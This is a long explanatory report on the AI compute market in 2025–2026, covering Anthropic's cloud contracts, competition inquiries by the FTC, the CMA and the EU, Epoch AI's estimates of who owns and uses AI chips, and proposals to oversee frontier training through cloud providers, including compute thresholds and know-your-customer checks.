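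Anthropic pays heavily for this flexibility. The June terms set a price of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, or roughly $5.30 per GPU-hour. That is well above the market rate for an H100, partly because some of the chips are newer. Anthropic told investors that it bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, at a significantly higher price than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. Its total computing bill rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in one quarter.

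### Smaller providers

Specialist GPU clouds give developers more suppliers, but many of these clouds can't build anything until a customer signs a contract. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's draft prospectus listed up to $86 billion of computing from two of them, Nscale and Lambda. Under the contracts' unusual conditions, Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, and $34.9 billion of Lambda's contract ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building.

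These providers also depend on very few customers. Microsoft and Anthropic account for 85 percent of Nscale's $103 billion in contracts, according to a headline carried with the Chinese news report *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍* (龙). According to a second headline there, Anthropic has a $13.7 billion contract with another small provider, Rum Group. CoreWeave, which went public in 2025, earned 62 percent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft.

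A hyperscaler can serve its own customers with capacity it rents from a smaller provider, so a developer with contracts at both a hyperscaler and a specialist cloud may have fewer independent sources of computing than its list of suppliers suggests. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was arriving late.

Nvidia has ties to many of the cloud providers that rent out GPUs. It owns shares in CoreWeave and agreed in 2025 to pay for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. A developer that moves from Azure to CoreWeave usually still depends on Nvidia's chips.

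Musk, who runs a competitor with other sources of income, predicted in October that most of the roughly 200 neoclouds would fail or merge because lenders had stopped financing companies that earn money only from AI data centers. Anthropic also added a warning to its amended prospectus that capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive if its suppliers can't get financing.

### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

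In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered five companies to hand over information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. FTC staff could read contracts that outsiders couldn't, though the published version of the study leaves out many of the contract terms.

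The FTC staff published their findings in January 2025. By then the three cloud providers had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers. The contracts had several features in common:

- **Equity and revenue.** The cloud providers received significant financial stakes and, in some cases, a share of the developer's revenue.
- **Control.** Some contracts gave the provider a right to be consulted or restricted the developer's dealings with other clouds.
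- **Spending.** The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services.
- **Information.** The partners shared technical and business information, which could include details of models, chips and finances.

These investments differ from ordinary ones because the developer must spend money on the provider's cloud. If a provider invests $1 billion and the developer has to spend $700 million of it there, most of the cash comes back to the provider as revenue. The provider also keeps its shares in the developer, and rival clouds can't compete for that $700 million.

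The staff identified three main risks to competition. The partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, a concern that MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025) also highlights. They could also raise the cost of switching clouds and give the cloud providers sensitive information that their competitors in AI don't have.

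The staff described these as possible effects and didn't claim to have shown that any of them had happened. The evidence also covers an early period, since the FTC sent its orders a year before OpenAI gained the right to look for new capacity elsewhere and more than two years before Anthropic signed with SpaceX.

Microsoft replied that its partnership had helped create one of the world's most successful AI startups and encouraged investment across the industry. Two of the FTC's five commissioners partly dissented. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, emphasized that AI could drive innovation, economic growth and productivity. He became the FTC's chairman three days later. The study placed no duties on the companies.

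### Cloud inquiries in Britain and the European Union

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the three partnerships as possible mergers and decided that it couldn't investigate any of them further under merger law. In its March 2025 decision on Microsoft, the most informative of the three, the CMA found that Microsoft had strongly influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had never gained control of it. The CMA took into account that OpenAI had recently become less reliant on Microsoft for computing.

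A separate CMA inquiry into the whole British cloud market concluded in July 2025 that competition wasn't working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of customer spending on basic computing services, and fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider in a year. The inquiry group blamed the low switching rate on technical obstacles and fees for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft's software licensing put rival clouds at a disadvantage. Microsoft answered that the cloud market had never been so dynamic and competitive, and Amazon called the proposed action unwarranted.

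The group couldn't itself impose special rules on the two companies, so it recommended that the CMA consider using its newer powers over dominant digital firms. In March 2026 the CMA chose to open a case on Microsoft's business software instead of on either company's cloud, after both offered to change their transfer fees and how their services work with others.

On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. They are the first cloud services the law covers, according to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission had opened the two cases in November 2025 and sent both companies its preliminary findings in June 2026.

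The Commission weighed several factors together, including size, number of users and the cost of switching. It found that proprietary technical features make it difficult to leave AWS or Microsoft Azure, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*. It also noted that the two companies have led the market for nearly two decades, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026).

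Amazon and Microsoft now have six months to make it easier for customers to move their data and to switch between software services on their clouds, or they risk fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. According to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, a third investigation, into whether the Digital Markets Act (DMA) suits cloud computing, is still open. When the cases began, Amazon argued that customers had plenty of choice and that designation could hold back invention or raise costs. Microsoft described the European cloud market as innovative and highly competitive.

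The British and European findings mainly concern businesses that run websites, databases and office software in the cloud. Moving data is a much smaller obstacle for a developer that trains language models. Copying GPT-3's full 2.8 TB checkpoint over a 100-gigabit connection would take under four minutes and cost about $250 at Amazon's standard price of 9 cents per gigabyte. Large collections of images and video cost more to move, but still little compared with a training run.

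A developer that wants to switch also needs another provider with thousands of connected GPUs available, software that works well on the new chips, and some way to deal with the minimum payments in its old contract. The new EU duties could help with software, but they don't create spare clusters or cancel a commitment that runs until 2036.

### Dependence and bargaining power

Anthropic describes its relationship with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "multifaceted and complex." The three supply its computing, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that they could put their own computing needs first and could use what they learn about its business to compete with it, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The FTC staff raised a similar concern about sensitive information. But companies list risks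 in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that a supplier has done either.

The same companies also control a growing part of Anthropic's sales through their cloud marketplaces, where customers buy Claude with their existing cloud accounts. These marketplaces provided 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic could therefore lose both computing and customers in a serious dispute with one of these providers. Google can also tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

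Anthropic has limited the influence of its large investors. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12 percent. Anthropic has also created a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, so large investments don't bring matching votes. Strategic business partners hold most of these shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Anthropic's software can run on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. The company spent years building the system that assigns work to these chips. The system lets it shift some work when one supplier is late or expensive, and threaten to do so in negotiations. Smaller developers rarely have the engineers to support four kinds of chip, so Anthropic's position is a poor guide to theirs.

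Suppliers also need their largest customers. Amazon's $110 billion contract with Anthropic is about 19 percent of the cloud orders that Amazon has signed but not yet delivered. That is a large share for one customer, but Amazon could survive losing Anthropic far more easily than SpaceX or Nscale could survive losing their largest customers.

Anthropic is now trying to rely less on the big cloud companies through Anthropic Direct. It leases chips and puts them in data centers that partners build and manage for it. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years. Some of the money may still come from those cloud companies. Forlini lists Google and Amazon among Anthropic's largest potential sources of financing in 2026, at $20 billion and $15 billion. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, could provide another $42 billion, partly as loans at 9 percent interest.

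A developer has the most bargaining power before it signs, when several providers want its business. Afterward, the minimum payments limit its choices for up to ten years. If rents fell sharply, Anthropic would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft the agreed amounts. In a shortage, a developer is safer with a long contract than a short one.

SpaceX can give notice on the first of its two agreements with Anthropic from January 2027. Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, but much of that is still unfinished. Of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable contracts, Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion by the end of September 2027. If SpaceX took its GPUs back in the spring, Anthropic would have to replace up to $3.1 billion of computing a month, and other suppliers may not have spare capacity.

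## Estimates of who owns and who uses AI chips

Five companies owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five leading AI developers probably used less than half of it. Only Google and Meta are in both groups. OpenAI and Anthropic use huge numbers of chips owned by other companies, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out many of the chips they own.

The maker, owner, user and location of a chip can all be different. At the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Nvidia designed the chips, Oracle owns them and OpenAI uses them. The site itself belongs at least partly to two other companies, Crusoe and Blue Owl. A claim that a few companies control AI could refer to any of these roles, and each has its own degree of concentration:

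| Role | Largest players | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Designing chips | Nvidia | About two-thirds of computing power sold by the end of 2025 |
| Owning chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71 percent at the end of 2025 |
| Using chips | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | Roughly 40 percent of running chips at the end of 2025 |
| Hosting chips | China and the United States | 49 of 101 public cloud regions with GPUs in October 2023 |

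Nvidia's share of AI chip design is based on two estimates in H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing power of different chips as a number of H100s. Nvidia had sold over 13 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales by all makers at about 20 million. Manufacturing depends on even fewer companies. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), note that Taiwan's TSMC dominates it and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

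### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

The five hyperscalers' share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nobody publishes a list of chip owners, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. For Microsoft's Nvidia chips in 2024, the calculation goes roughly like this:

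1. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia put Microsoft's purchases at about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue.
2. Data centers brought in about 88 percent of that revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers bought nothing else. Microsoft's share of data center revenue was therefore about 21 percent.
3. Hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less than smaller clouds. They make up about half the market, so each dollar buys them 3 to 6 percent more chips than it buys the average customer. This brings Microsoft's share of the chips to about 22 percent.

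Epoch AI checks its estimates against two kinds of company disclosure. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its largest four or five customers provide about half of its data center revenue, so the estimated shares for those customers have to add up to about half. The hyperscalers also report their capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during a rapid AI expansion, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of the share to about 13 percent.

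The estimate for CoreWeave starts from filings that give the number of GPUs and the power capacity of its data centers. It comes to about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 4 percent of the world total. At typical rents, the chips CoreWeave had running would have earned about $4.9 billion that year. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion, which supports the estimate well.

Other parts of the estimate are weaker. The estimates of Oracle's purchases in 2024 and the split of AMD's sales depend largely on Omdia's figures. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China in 2024 and 2025. The upper figure would be 8 percent of all the computing power sold. An earlier version of Epoch AI's ownership estimate gave the hyperscalers about two-thirds of the total, up from roughly 60 percent. The increase was similar in both versions, so it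 is more certain than the hyperscalers' exact share.

By late November 2026, the published series still ended with 2025. Epoch AI expected the world's stock of computing power to roughly triple in 2026, so the chips on which the 71 percent figure is based may make up only about a third of the total by the end of the year.

The newer evidence is mixed. Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the five hyperscalers. But shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is more than half the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025, though some of the new chips are probably for Anthropic.

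### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate for dense 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, and Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations per second, counts as 0.66.

Peak rates are only a rough guide to training speed. Nvidia's GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, but Blackwell GPUs were only 2.2 times as fast as Hopper GPUs in their first MLPerf results. The conversion also leaves out memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, because inference depends more on memory bandwidth.

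A total in H100-equivalents doesn't show whether the chips share the fast network that a large training run needs, and it can include chips that aren't running yet. Epoch AI mostly counts chips when the maker records the sale, and buyers then need time to install them. About 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six.

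### How much the leading developers use

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's figures for its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's fleet and a rough estimate of DeepMind's share |
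| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's fleet and a rough estimate of the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about its data centers |

The estimate for OpenAI is fairly reliable. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI converted to chips by assuming that OpenAI used the same mix as Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave nearly the same result, 1.64 million.

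The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but OpenAI had an interest in how investors saw its rival. Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Both figures could be right if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or if its Amazon and Google chips were cheaper to rent.

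For DeepMind, Epoch AI started with Google's running chips, about 3.42 million H100-equivalents. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning computing serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind's models used 35 percent of the cloud half and that DeepMind used 57 percent of the rest:

3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million

The 35 and 57 percent figures are largely guesswork, so DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI. Meta's figure is also largely guesswork. Its recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements, also run on large transformers, and the estimate that they use about half of Meta's chips is based partly on offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast.

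The five median estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38 percent of the 16 million running if installation took three months, or 51 percent of the 12 million running if it took six. But a longer delay would also mean fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were running, which would lower the estimates for their labs. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five used less than half is therefore probably right, but not by a wide margin.

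The rest of the world's chips run recommendation systems, smaller developers' language models, image and video generators, and models for biology and robotics. Some serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's customers, and counting these could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25 percent.

Use is becoming more concentrated. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with a combined 20 percent of the world's computing power and both kept growing at that rate, they would reach 40 percent in about two and a half years and 80 percent within five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration rather than a forecast. Long before the two companies reached 80 percent, their growth would depend on how fast the whole industry could make chips.

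### Developers that rent and developers that own

Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips, they can expand only if other companies build data centers for them. Google, Meta and SpaceX decide how to divide their chips between their AI labs and other uses. DeepMind competes for chips with Google's advertising business and cloud customers, and Meta's lab competes with recommendation systems that support more than $200 billion a year in advertising.

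SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, but renting the Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million. From October, SpaceX rented another 110,000 GPUs, or roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents, to Google.

Large owners also rent from others. Google owns more AI computing power than any other company and still rents from SpaceX. Meta has signed contracts with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. Microsoft rents from specialist clouds and was almost certainly the customer that provided 72 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. If Epoch AI counted chips by who had access to them, part of CoreWeave's 4 percent share would move to Microsoft.

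A company can own AI chips but have little day-to-day control over them. For example, Oracle can't move the chips in Abilene to another customer while its contract with OpenAI lasts, and OpenAI decides what to train on them.

### Compute North and Compute South

Location decides which government has direct legal power over a machine. To map it, Lehdonvirta and colleagues studied the websites and customer interfaces of six cloud providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. In October 2023 these companies had 187 cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centers in one area. The researchers recorded which Nvidia GPUs customers could rent in each region and sorted the world's countries into three groups:

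| Group | Countries | GPUs for rent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 17, including the United States and China | A100s or H100s, suited to training |
| Compute South | 13, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa | Only the older V100, better suited to running finished models |
| Compute Desert | All others | None |

China had 27 regions with GPUs and the United States had 22, but most of the Chinese regions offered only V100s. Customers could rent H100s in just nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. US export controls help explain why China had older chips, but not why most other countries did too.

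The researchers heard another explanation in interviews with ten experts. Few customers train large models, and those who do can usually send the work to a distant data center without much loss of speed, so providers concentrate their best chips in a few places. Voice assistants and similar products respond faster when the server is nearby, so providers spread the chips that run them more widely.

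The census counted regions rather than chips, so a region with a few A100s had the same weight as one with thousands. None of the ten experts would say how many GPUs any region had, although they generally agreed that American regions probably had more. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or about a twentieth as many as the largest American site.

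The researchers also left out TPUs, private clusters, government supercomputers and smaller clouds. Finland falls in the Compute Desert even though its LUMI supercomputer has 11,912 AMD GPUs.

The census's geographic data are also out of date. Malaysia had only V100s for rent in 2023, but by November 2026 it had one of the largest data centers tracked by Epoch AI, with 473 megawatts of computing equipment. The census listed no GPUs in the United Arab Emirates, but Epoch AI projects that a data center for OpenAI will open there in December 2026 with about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

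Most of the largest sites are still in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to track facilities that held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power by September 2026. The United States has more of these facilities than any other country, including 15 in Texas. Coverage is incomplete, and smaller data centers are harder to find.

### How many companies can host a frontier run

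A high ownership share doesn't mean that only five companies can host a large training run. At the end of 2025 SpaceX owned about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, yet by late November 2026 it had the largest single data center. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for that month:

| Data center | Owner of the chips | Main users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1.48 million |
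| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 0.82 million |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 0.77 million |
| Pryor (North) | Google | Google DeepMind | 0.64 million |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene, 1,037 megawatts against 824, but about 20 percent less computing capacity, because its Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt. The power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so the order of similar sites is uncertain. A site's total is an upper limit on the size of a training run there, because several customers may share the site and its buildings may not be on the same network.

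The number of companies that could host a training run depends on its size. At least six had a site with more than 600,000 H100-equivalents, but only SpaceX and Oracle had one with more than a million. At least nine had a site with at least 100,000, about the size of the largest cluster in Meta's published tests. The additional three were CoreWeave, the smaller cloud provider Fluidstack and China's Alibaba, which had each reached that size by mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's site-by-site data.

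A new customer would have fewer choices, because most of these sites already have tenants. The hyperscalers also can't rent out everything they own. Meta, which owns about 11 percent of the world's AI computing power, has no cloud division. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 60 percent, but Google keeps about half of its share, or 12 percentage points, for itself. The four could therefore offer outsiders at most about 47 percent of the world total, and Amazon and Microsoft need part of that for their own products.

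Specialist clouds add suppliers, but few are large. CoreWeave cites an outside estimate that it was bigger than the next 15 specialist clouds in the United States and Europe combined. Roughly a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI doesn't track individually, including dozens of small clouds and projects backed by national governments. Nvidia invests in specialist clouds partly to keep a few big buyers from dominating its market.

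In-house chips have made developers less dependent on Nvidia but have concentrated ownership. The five hyperscalers own around 60 percent of Nvidia's computing power. Their share of all AI chips is higher, mainly because Google and Amazon rented out the chips they designed instead of selling them. TPUs made up about three-quarters of Google's fleet at the end of 2025.

Direct sales of TPUs could reverse this effect. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of them through Broadcom, which supplies the chips for Google. Broadcom plans to deliver one gigawatt in 2026, which would be about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is more computing power than Anthropic used from all its suppliers at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own these chips, but Anthropic's later prospectus includes large chip leases, so outsiders may find it harder to tell who owns the TPUs.

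## Arguments for overseeing AI through cloud providers

A government that wants to know who is training a very large model could ask the companies that run the data centers. The argument for relying on them has four steps:

1. The most capable models take very large amounts of compute to train.
2. Outsiders can detect that much compute, measure it and withhold it.
3. Only a few companies host enough of it for such a run.
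4. Those companies can therefore help governments enforce rules on AI.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for governing AI through compute by comparing it with the other things a developer needs: data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, and whoever holds one can disconnect a user. A regulator can also count chips and look up their speeds, but has no comparable way to measure talent.

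Large clusters are also easy to notice. The servers for 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting the network and cooling, and the owner needs permits and a power supply. Satellites can photograph the building, but a photograph doesn't show what the computers inside are doing, and most large data centers hold ordinary servers.

Sastry and colleagues consider it insufficient for the most severe risks to regulate only how people use finished models. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so someone who stole a copy could use it unnoticed. A model could also do harm inside the company that built it, before any release.

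Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, co-wrote this paper and the three others that set out most of the argument below. The case for overseeing AI through cloud providers therefore comes largely from one circle of researchers, who also raise many of the objections to it.

### How many GPUs a threshold means

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act adds duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required US developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

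At 40 percent of its BF16 peak, an H100 does 396 trillion useful operations per second, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes

10²⁶ / (3.96 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 70 million GPU-hours

or about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give a figure of around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. The chip's BF16 peak gives only about 38,000 at that utilization.

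Researchers disagree widely about where to set thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set thresholds. These four would ban training at thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest proposal would also require licensing or monitoring from 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in 18 days.

| Training compute | H100s for 90 days | Rent at $3.10 an hour | Where the threshold appears |
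|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 32 | $0.2 million | Executive Order 14110, for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| 10²⁴ | 325 | $2.2 million | Ban in one proposal |
| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | $22 million | EU AI Act; ban in one proposal |
| 10²⁶ | 32,500 | $217 million | Executive Order 14110 |
| 10²⁷ | 325,000 | $2.2 billion | Ban in two proposals |

Reaching the same compute threshold takes fewer chips each year. At the speed Nvidia measured for the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3, a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 7,800 GPUs, which fit in 108 racks.

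The claim that few companies can host a large training run is much stronger for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP than for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. By late 2026, at least nine companies had a site equivalent to 100,000 or more H100s, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The largest site could do so in two days. A much smaller provider can host a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. CoreWeave used 3,584 H100s for a single benchmark run in June 2023.

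Executive Order 14110 also required owners to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s in BF16, or half as many in FP8. An owner of 32,500 H100s could therefore have completed a reportable training run in 90 days while staying below the cluster threshold. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the order would have missed some clusters capable of frontier training.

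### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They include companies that supply computing only to themselves.

As securers, cloud providers would protect models from theft. They already guard their buildings, update firmware and keep customers' workloads separate. Heim and colleagues judge these measures sufficient against most opportunistic attackers if customers also take precautions, but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. They suggest stricter security standards for data centers that can train frontier models.

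As record keepers, cloud providers would store information about who used how much computing, which they already do for billing. They could keep most of the records to themselves and hand them over when a regulator has legal grounds to ask, for example after an accident.

A cloud provider acting as a verifier checks whether a customer's account of its work is true. If a developer told the government that it had trained ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each, the provider could check whether the servers had run as ten separate groups or as one.

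A cloud provider acting as an enforcer refuses or cuts off service. Providers can already suspend an account, but they can't block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to decide who gets access, because providers earn money by granting it.

These roles give governments very different amounts of power. A regulator can use record keeping to learn what has happened, and enforcement to prevent a company from training a model at all. A country could adopt record keeping without enforcement.

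### What a provider can see

The table summarizes Heim and colleagues' findings on the information available to providers, based on public documents and interviews with six of them.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it reveals | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details | Yes | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly |
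| Power use, traffic between servers | Often | Likely type and size of the job | Partly, at a cost in efficiency |
| Activity inside the chips | Some do | A closer count of operations | Partly, at a cost in efficiency |
| Code, training data, settings | No | What the model is and what it learns | |

A provider can calculate an upper limit on a customer's computation from billing records alone. A customer that rents 32,500 H100s for 90 days can do at most 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in BF16, or twice that in FP8. The actual amount depends on utilization. Power readings help narrow the estimate, but power doesn't rise in proportion to useful work.

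The total is also a poor measure of any single training run, because a leading developer uses most of its research computing for experiments. Such a developer could use several times 10²⁶ FLOP in a year without training any one model above the threshold.

A provider can partly infer from network traffic how a customer divided its computing between training models and serving users. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that serving users requires constant internet traffic, while a training cluster usually reads data stored nearby. Training also produces regular exchanges between servers. Reinforcement learning mixes the two kinds of work, which probably makes them harder to tell apart.

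Software can learn to recognize such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished AI jobs using ten kinds of model with 95 percent accuracy. But in such tests, researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and nobody tried to fool the software.

Even 95 percent accuracy might be too low. Suppose 20 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs are reportable training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It would correctly flag 19 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers also ask customers what they are doing and follow up on doubtful cases.

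A provider can't see whether the training data include dangerous biology, or whether the developer ran a required safety test. Confidential computing might eventually help. The H100 and some other chips have a protected area that hides code and data from the provider but can issue a signed statement about them. A developer could use such a statement to prove that it ran a certain test without revealing the model. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated the method for this purpose in commercial use.

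### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing. It would work roughly like this:

1. The provider converts each customer's chip-hours into FLOP and keeps a running total, with warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.
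2. Before the customer reaches the threshold, the provider checks its registration, directors and beneficial owners. These are people who control the company or own at least 25 percent of it.
3. The customer states what it will use the computing for. The provider watches for large changes, such as a pattern that looks like training from a customer that said it would only run finished models.
4. The provider reports high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs include unclear funding, a place on a US sanctions list, and a request for far more computing than leading models normally need.
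5. If a customer reaches the threshold without passing the checks, the provider cuts off access.

For a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the warnings would come on days 45 and 72. At the largest data center of late 2026, the first warning would come after about a day. Egan and Heim expect providers to usually know much earlier, because customers have to negotiate such large orders in advance.

They propose starting with a threshold around the training compute of GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, and reviewing it regularly. They expect most customers to be either far below it or far above it. A running total of each customer's compute could still include some companies unintentionally. A business that kept 1,000 H100s busy would reach a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in under ten months, even if it never trained a large model. A practical rule would have to count compute over a limited period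 or separate training from other uses.

Experience with banks suggests that a reporting duty for cloud providers would need enforcement. US regulators largely neglected the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Some customers then began splitting up transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring.

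Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Checking AI developers should cost far less because there are so few of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies do frontier training runs, each once or twice a year.

In spring 2026, US cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Its author, a fellow at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that providers' informal knowledge of their large customers is no substitute for a duty to check and report.

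### Cheaper training and gains after training

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. If the amount halved every year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ a little over three years later. A fixed compute threshold would then miss new models as capable as those it used to cover.

Sastry and colleagues reply that the leading developers benefit from the same algorithms and combine them with more compute. New abilities would therefore still appear first in the largest models, which regulators can find. Governments could use the time before these abilities spread to prepare defenses.

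That reply depends on large increases in compute continuing to make models much better. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that the gains from added compute will shrink, so developers with little money could end up with models close to the best. Limits on compute would then do little to keep frontier abilities from spreading.

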